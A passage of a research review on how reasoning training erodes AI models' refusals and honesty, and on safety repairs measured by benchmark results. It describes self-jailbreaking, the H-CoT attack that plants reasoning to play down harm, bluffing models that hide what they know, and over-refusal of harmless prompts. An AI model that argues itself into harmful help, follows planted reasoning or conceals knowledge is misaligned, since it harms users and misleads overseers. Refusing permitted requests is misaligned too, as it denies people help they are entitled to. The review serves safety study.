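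SafeChain's much larger set of safety examples had less effect. Jiang and colleagues built it from R1-Distill-Llama-70B's safe responses, including their reasoning traces. When they trained the models on GPT-3.5's answers to the same requests, unsafe responses fell below 5%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on a programming test dropped from 39.3% to 14.5%. With the SafeChain examples, its score was 39.6%. The content and format of safety examples evidently matter more than their number.

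About 37% of the repaired s1.1-7B's safe responses still had at least one excuse in their reasoning traces, but the model refused anyway, and its compliance score had fallen. An excuse alone is therefore not enough to produce an unsafe answer. Excuses seem to lead to unsafe answers mainly when training has already made the model more compliant.

### Suppressed or erased

Yong and Bach distinguish self-jailbreaking from forgetting because the models still recognize that the requests are harmful. But a model can recognize harm without tending to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that base models that seldom refuse also respond internally to harmful prompts. A model could therefore lose everything it learned in safety training and still recognize from its pretraining that theft or violence is harmful.

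The strongest evidence for suppression is that both OpenThinker models refused again when they couldn't write a reasoning trace. s1.1 looks more like a mixture of suppression and erasure. About a third of the 32B model's lost refusals came back when it couldn't write a trace, and the 7B model leaned toward compliance before its trace began. Neither term fits the R1-distilled models with base parents well, because they had little refusal to suppress or erase.

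The small repairs are also ambiguous, because they might work either by reconnecting a disposition that survived or by quickly teaching a new one to a model that already recognizes harm. To test this, researchers could train R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a model with the same reasoning ability that had never seen any safety examples on the same 700 examples. If R1-Distill-Qwen-7B needed far fewer examples to reach the same refusal rate, that would suggest it had kept some of the earlier disposition.

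Honesty may not follow the same pattern as refusal. In Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models, a truth probe still distinguished true from false cases after the models had stopped reporting the difference, so the models seem to have suppressed this information rather than lost it. But when Yao and colleagues trained probes to detect a model's uncertainty from its activations, they found that models trained only by reinforcement learning or only by SFT had lost some of that information. Models trained with both had more of it than before. In Yin and colleagues' tool experiments, reinforcement learning substantially changed how the early and middle layers represented requests for tools, so the effect wasn't confined to the last step before the answer.

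These findings don't settle whether selection or neglect caused the loss of refusal, because either could leave a model that recognizes harm and complies. A reward for correct answers could strengthen a habit of always solving the problem, and so could imitating thousands of traces in which the problem always gets solved. For models made by SFT, the s1.1 results favor neglect, since there was no reward and 50 added examples prevented most of the loss. Those results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. Yong and Bach list two models in their study, UniReason and Nemotron, as trained only by reinforcement learning, but neither provides the missing evidence. Nemotron began as a distilled model, and the paper gives UniReason's parent only as "Qwen3", which could mean a base model or one that had already learned to refuse.

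## Models given safety data during or after reasoning training

If reasoning models refuse less because their training neglected safety data, adding a modest amount of it should restore refusal. The models should also keep their reasoning ability, because under this explanation reasoning and refusing don't conflict.

Even if fine-tuning on refusals makes a model refuse more often, that doesn't show why refusals had become rare. It could also work on a model whose reward had discouraged refusing. Most of the R1-distilled models also rarely refused before distillation, so safety data mostly teaches them new behavior.

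### Repairs of R1 and its distilled models

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the smallest of the large repair efforts, used 1,000 examples. The team collected about 41,000 distinct harmful requests and wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm. R1 answered every request with the relevant policy in its prompt, and GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of topics and sources.

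They fine-tuned five distilled models on this set. In the table, "safe" is the average share of responses to four sets of harmful requests that Llama Guard classified as safe, and "reasoning" is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and knowledge.

| Size | Instruct sibling, safe | Distilled model, safe before and after | Distilled model, reasoning before and after |
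|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 81.6% | 35.8%, 90.3% | 44.2, 43.0 |
| 7B | 80.7% | 45.4%, 93.3% | 60.4, 57.4 |
| 8B | 85.0% | 55.7%, 94.6% | 56.3, 55.2 |
| 14B | 86.5% | 64.5%, 95.6% | 70.2, 68.8 |
| 32B | 88.0% | 68.4%, 96.1% | 74.8, 76.1 |

Every distilled model was safer than its instruct counterpart, and reasoning scores fell by 1.1 points on average. That average gives AIME, which has 30 questions, the same weight as MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000. Four of the five models improved slightly on MMLU-Pro, so there is little sign of a broad loss of reasoning ability.

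Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained three instruct models on the same 1,000 examples. This tests the neglect explanation better than repairing the distilled models alone. Before this training, the instruct models averaged 82.4% safe and the distilled models of the same sizes averaged 45.6%. Afterwards, the instruct models averaged 93.1% and the distilled models 92.7%. The two groups also scored about the same on the disguised requests of WildJailbreak, at 88.5% and 88.4%, so the tie isn't just the result of an easy test. If a habit of long reasoning made refusal hard to learn, the distilled models should still have been less safe than the instruct models.

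The format of the examples favored the distilled models. When the team removed the reasoning traces and kept only the answers, the instruct models reached 96.7% and the distilled models 74.3%. When each group gets the format that suits it, a 4-point gap remains.

A larger set of safety examples had more serious side effects. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told R1 to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk, had it write 15,000 examples, and threw out any that didn't end in a refusal. After fine-tuning on these examples, the distilled models gave almost no harmful help on the plain requests of StrongReject. The side effects appeared on XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound similar. Each cell in the table gives the result before and after fine-tuning, and the last column averages the four reasoning tests.

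| Size | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5%, 85.5% | 18.0%, 72.0% | 40.8, 38.8 |
| 7B | 35.5%, 98.0% | 8.4%, 88.8% | 59.5, 58.5 |
| 8B | 24.5%, 87.0% | 6.8%, 35.6% | 55.4, 54.6 |
| 14B | 24.5%, 87.0% | 4.8%, 23.6% | 68.0, 69.1 |
| 32B | 26.5%, 81.0% | 4.8%, 18.8% | 71.0, 69.9 |

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the rise in refusals of harmless prompts slight, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The 7B model got worse at telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones. It had refused unsafe prompts 27 points more often, but afterwards the difference was only 9 points. The three larger models got better at this, with the difference growing from about 20 points to between 51 and 63, but they also refused many harmless prompts.

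The paper's averages show general ability rising in four of the five models, but those averages include TruthfulQA. A model can raise its TruthfulQA score by declining to answer, because a refusal contains no false statement. On the four reasoning tests alone, four of the five models lost about one or two points.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the models refused harmless requests because the training data contained none. STAR-1 supports this. Models trained on its 1,000 harmful requests also refused too often. After 915 harmless requests with similar wording were added, two of these models answered 78.1% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 68.9%, but their safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

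Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom gave safety training to the full R1 as well as the distilled models. They used about 50,000 examples and mixed ordinary reasoning problems in with the safety data to preserve the models' abilities. On the team's Chinese benchmark, R1's refusals of risky questions rose from 67.6% to 81.0%, and its accuracy at identifying risky content rose from 71.4% to 91.7%. Both results were higher than V3's. Programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points across the models, while some mathematics and science scores rose and others fell. The team did not test the models on harmless requests, so some of the new refusals may be unwanted.

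### When the repair costs reasoning

*SAVeR²* (2026), a recent method for safety training by reinforcement learning, gives a definition of what these repairs cost. If $J_r(\theta_0)$ is a model's reasoning score before safety training and $J_r(\theta)$ its score afterwards, the safety tax is

$$\max\big(0,\ J_r(\theta_0)-J_r(\theta)\big)$$

By this measure, STAR-1's tax was 3.0 points for the 7B model and zero for the 32B.

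Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a far higher tax in *Safety Tax*, the paper that gave it its name. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, which was trained from an instruct model and so started with refusal behavior that reasoning training could weaken, on two sets of 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, which they made, every trace consists of the sentence "I should not answer this question!" and is followed by a refusal. The other set was a sample of SafeChain, which has long traces that vary by request. The reasoning score is the average of AIME, MATH500 and the science test GPQA.

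| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct parent | 16.7% | 40.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3 |

Training on DirectRefusal reduced the model's reasoning ability by more than reasoning training had increased it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Results from STAR-1, which has the same number of examples, suggest it can be avoided.

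The content of the traces is one likely reason for the difference. Huang and colleagues used the same training procedure for both sets, so the gap between losing 31 points and losing 7 must come from the data. Training on a thousand copies of one short sentence may teach a model to stop thinking. But length alone can't explain the difference, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter safety traces gave a better balance of safety and reasoning.

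Another possible explanation is how closely the safety examples resemble what the model would write anyway. R1 wrote the traces in STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, and the models trained on them had already learned to imitate R1. Huang and colleagues suspected something similar after training two models on SafeChain, which came from R1-Distill-Llama-70B. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA, while s1.1-32B lost 7. GPQA has 198 questions, so chance could produce either change.

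A later retest in *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It applied the STAR-1 method to three models and averaged 16 attempts at each AIME problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell from 51.9 to 49.0, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B's rose from 44.4 to 47.1. Qwen3-8B, which didn't learn its style from R1 in the same way, dropped from 60.0 to 46.0. SafeChain fits the pattern less well, because it lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score from 44.4 to 37.5 even though a larger model from the same family had written the data.

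Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate (the size of each update) five times STAR-1's and ten times RealSafe-R1's. Larger updates can damage abilities that the new data doesn't exercise. None of these studies varied the learning rate while keeping the model and data fixed, so how much it contributed to the damage is unknown.

### Safety through reinforcement learning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning can restore safety. They used DAPO, an algorithm closely related to GRPO, with 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. A response received a reward of 1 if it was safe and, for harmless prompts, not a refusal. All other responses received 0. Each cell below gives the original model's score, then the scores after training on STAR-1 and after reinforcement learning.

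| Model | Safe on StrongReject | Answered harmless prompts | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.1%, 98.1%, 95.6% | 91.2%, 73.6%, 95.2% | 51.9, 49.0, 50.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.4%, 99.8%, 99.3% | 96.4%, 85.2%, 91.2% | 44.4, 47.1, 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2%, 100.0%, 99.5% | 98.8%, 87.6%, 98.5% | 60.0, 46.0, 60.0 |

The reward made the two distilled models almost as safe as STAR-1 did, with far fewer unwanted refusals and almost no change in mathematics performance. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so it doesn't have to imitate another style, which may be why Qwen3-8B kept its score. The harmless prompts in the reward presumably explain most of the difference in unwanted refusals.

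These runs came after reasoning training, whereas Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) made safety part of it in *COSMO-RL*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that reads images as well as text, on long reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to reward general ability in a first stage, and ability, safety and ethical judgment together in a second. They put ability first because safety learned early tends to fade during later training on hard tasks, as the neglect explanation predicts.

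The finished model averaged 85.2% on four safety benchmarks, up from 63.4% for the starting model, and answered 99.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 91.2%. Ding and colleagues report that its reasoning held steady or improved. The evidence that it makes fewer unwanted refusals is weaker than the XSTest score suggests. On the harmless half of another benchmark, which combines images and text, it scored 86.5%, while each of the four commercial models tested scored at least 97.8%.

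### How far the repairs carry over

A model can learn to refuse plain harmful requests without learning to refuse the same requests in disguise. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained on STAR-1 responded safely to 98.1% of StrongReject prompts, but to only 75.0% of WildJailbreak and 69.0% of Fortress, which are both sets of adversarial prompts. Instruct models have the same weakness. In Wang, Tu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 95.5% of StrongReject prompts and 57.2% of WildJailbreak prompts.

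Reasoning models have their own weakness, because an attacker can plant text in their reasoning. An attack called H-CoT adds innocent-looking reasoning steps that gradually play down how serious a request is. Against a version of this attack built from R1's traces, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave no safe responses. Training on STAR-1 raised the share of safe responses to only 1.0%, and plain reinforcement learning raised it to 3.0%.

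*Self-ReSET* trains a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning, which fine-tuning on finished examples of good behavior never requires. During training, a guard model reads each trace as the model writes it and marks the first token at which the reasoning turns unsafe. The software stores the trace up to that point, later makes the model continue from there, and rewards it for ending safely. With this method, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was safe on 91.3% of WildJailbreak prompts and 23.5% of H-CoT prompts, and scored 52.9 on AIME.

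Three quarters of the H-CoT attacks still worked. A repair that looks complete on plain requests can evidently leave a good deal undone.

### Rewarding factual reasoning steps

For hallucination, the nearest equivalent to adding safety data is to reward factually supported reasoning as well as correct answers. Li and Ng trained three ordinary models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. For the factual questions, a checking model compared each sentence of the reasoning with the relevant passages. A sentence scored +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer, plus the average of the sentence scores.

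The method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), also adjusts the update for individual sentences. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response has an advantage of +1.73 but contains a sentence that Wikipedia contradicts, FSPO gives the tokens in that sentence −1.73. If a response has an advantage of −0.58, the tokens in a supported sentence get +0.58. This lets the model learn from a true step in a response with a wrong answer, and keeps it from learning an invented fact just because the answer was right.

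Each cell gives the parent's score and then the trained model's. Higher is better throughout.

| Parent | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.2, 58.4 | 48.0, 83.0 | 39.5, 52.0 | 35.7, 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7, 54.0 | 38.4, 64.7 | 32.0, 50.0 | 51.6, 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4, 41.1 | 36.7, 67.1 | 12.2, 42.0 | 33.1, 68.3 |

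All three models became more truthful and better at mathematics than their exact parent models, so reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't have to increase hallucination. The HaluEval gains may overstate the improvement in truthfulness, though, because all three parents scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They must have failed partly for a reason other than not knowing the answer, such as not giving a clear choice, and training may have fixed that.

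Li and Ng also trained the Qwen base model with plain GRPO on the same mixture, rewarding only the final answer. FSPO did better on HaluEval throughout training, and since the data was the same, the reward accounts for the difference. This shows that a reward can improve accuracy, but not that the plain reward reduced it.

FSPO gives no reward for "I don't know" as a final answer, and a sentence expressing doubt would normally count as neutral. Shi, Zhao and Song's unanswerable problems addressed abstention directly and had a much larger effect on it. Li and Ng also started with ordinary base and instruct models, so their experiment shows how to prevent the problem but not how to repair a model like R1.

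### Teaching a model to reason about safety rules

OpenAI has trained its reasoning models since o1 to use their reasoning for safety. Its method, deliberative alignment, dates from 2024 and served for both o1 and o3. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it works:

1. Developers take a prompt that raises a safety question and add the text of the relevant policy, with an instruction to consult it.
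2. A reasoning model writes a trace that refers to the policy, decides whether to comply or refuse, and answers.
3. A second reasoning model, which also has the policy, judges the answers and discards unsafe ones.
4. Developers remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the original prompt, the trace and the answer. The model has to recall the rules, because it no longer sees them.
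5. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing when it should.

STAR-1 is a small, open imitation of the first four steps. Its success suggests that a model can benefit from these steps without training on OpenAI's scale.

A weakness of this approach is that the model learns to judge the request more than the answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues give two prompts that ask for the same electrical details for remotely igniting a pyrotechnic compound. o3 answered in full the one that reads like a technical exercise but refused the one that sounds a little more suspicious.

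OpenAI's replacement, safe completions, went into GPT-5. Fine-tuning now teaches three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The bigger change is in the reward. One reward model scores how well the response complies with the policy ($s$) and another scores how helpful it is ($h$), both from 0 to 1, and the final reward is

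$$r=h\times s$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. For example, the reward models might score four responses to a risky but possibly legitimate question as follows.

| Response | $s$ | $h$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Answer with slightly too much detail | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
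| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A bare refusal is safe but receives little reward, so training encourages the model to give as much help as it safely can. Both reward models score only the final response, unlike R1's safety reward.

To compare safe completions with refusal training, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues trained two models that resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training, then tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained on safe completions was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. On 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found its response more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

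The released models show a larger gap, though they differ in many ways besides safety training. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 points safer than o3 on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses were also less harmful. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

All four of these models reason before answering, so the results can't show how GPT-5 Thinking compares with a version of itself without reasoning training. They do show how much a reasoning model's safety depends on the reward its developers choose. A model trained this way may refuse less often than o3 while giving away less dangerous information, so a test that only counted refusals would wrongly rank o3 as safer.

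### Reasoning models in 2026

Reasoning models no longer rank at the bottom in recent safety comparisons. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by Huawei researchers, measures how often attacks succeed against 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking. The Qwen model also gave fewer unsafe answers than its instruct counterpart in *FlagEval Findings Report*.

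The Huawei team credits the models' built-in reasoning and self-reflection. A ranking can't establish that, because developers also differ in how much safety training they do. The two GPT-OSS models, for example, come from OpenAI, which has put safety policies into its models' reasoning since o1. The team also warns that distillation and other training after the base stage may systematically weaken safety. Both findings make sense if a model's safety depends more on whether its developers kept safety in the training than on whether it reasons.

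Factual accuracy has no comparable good news, since the 2026 Gemini models still often treated Jung and Gonen's made-up terms as real.
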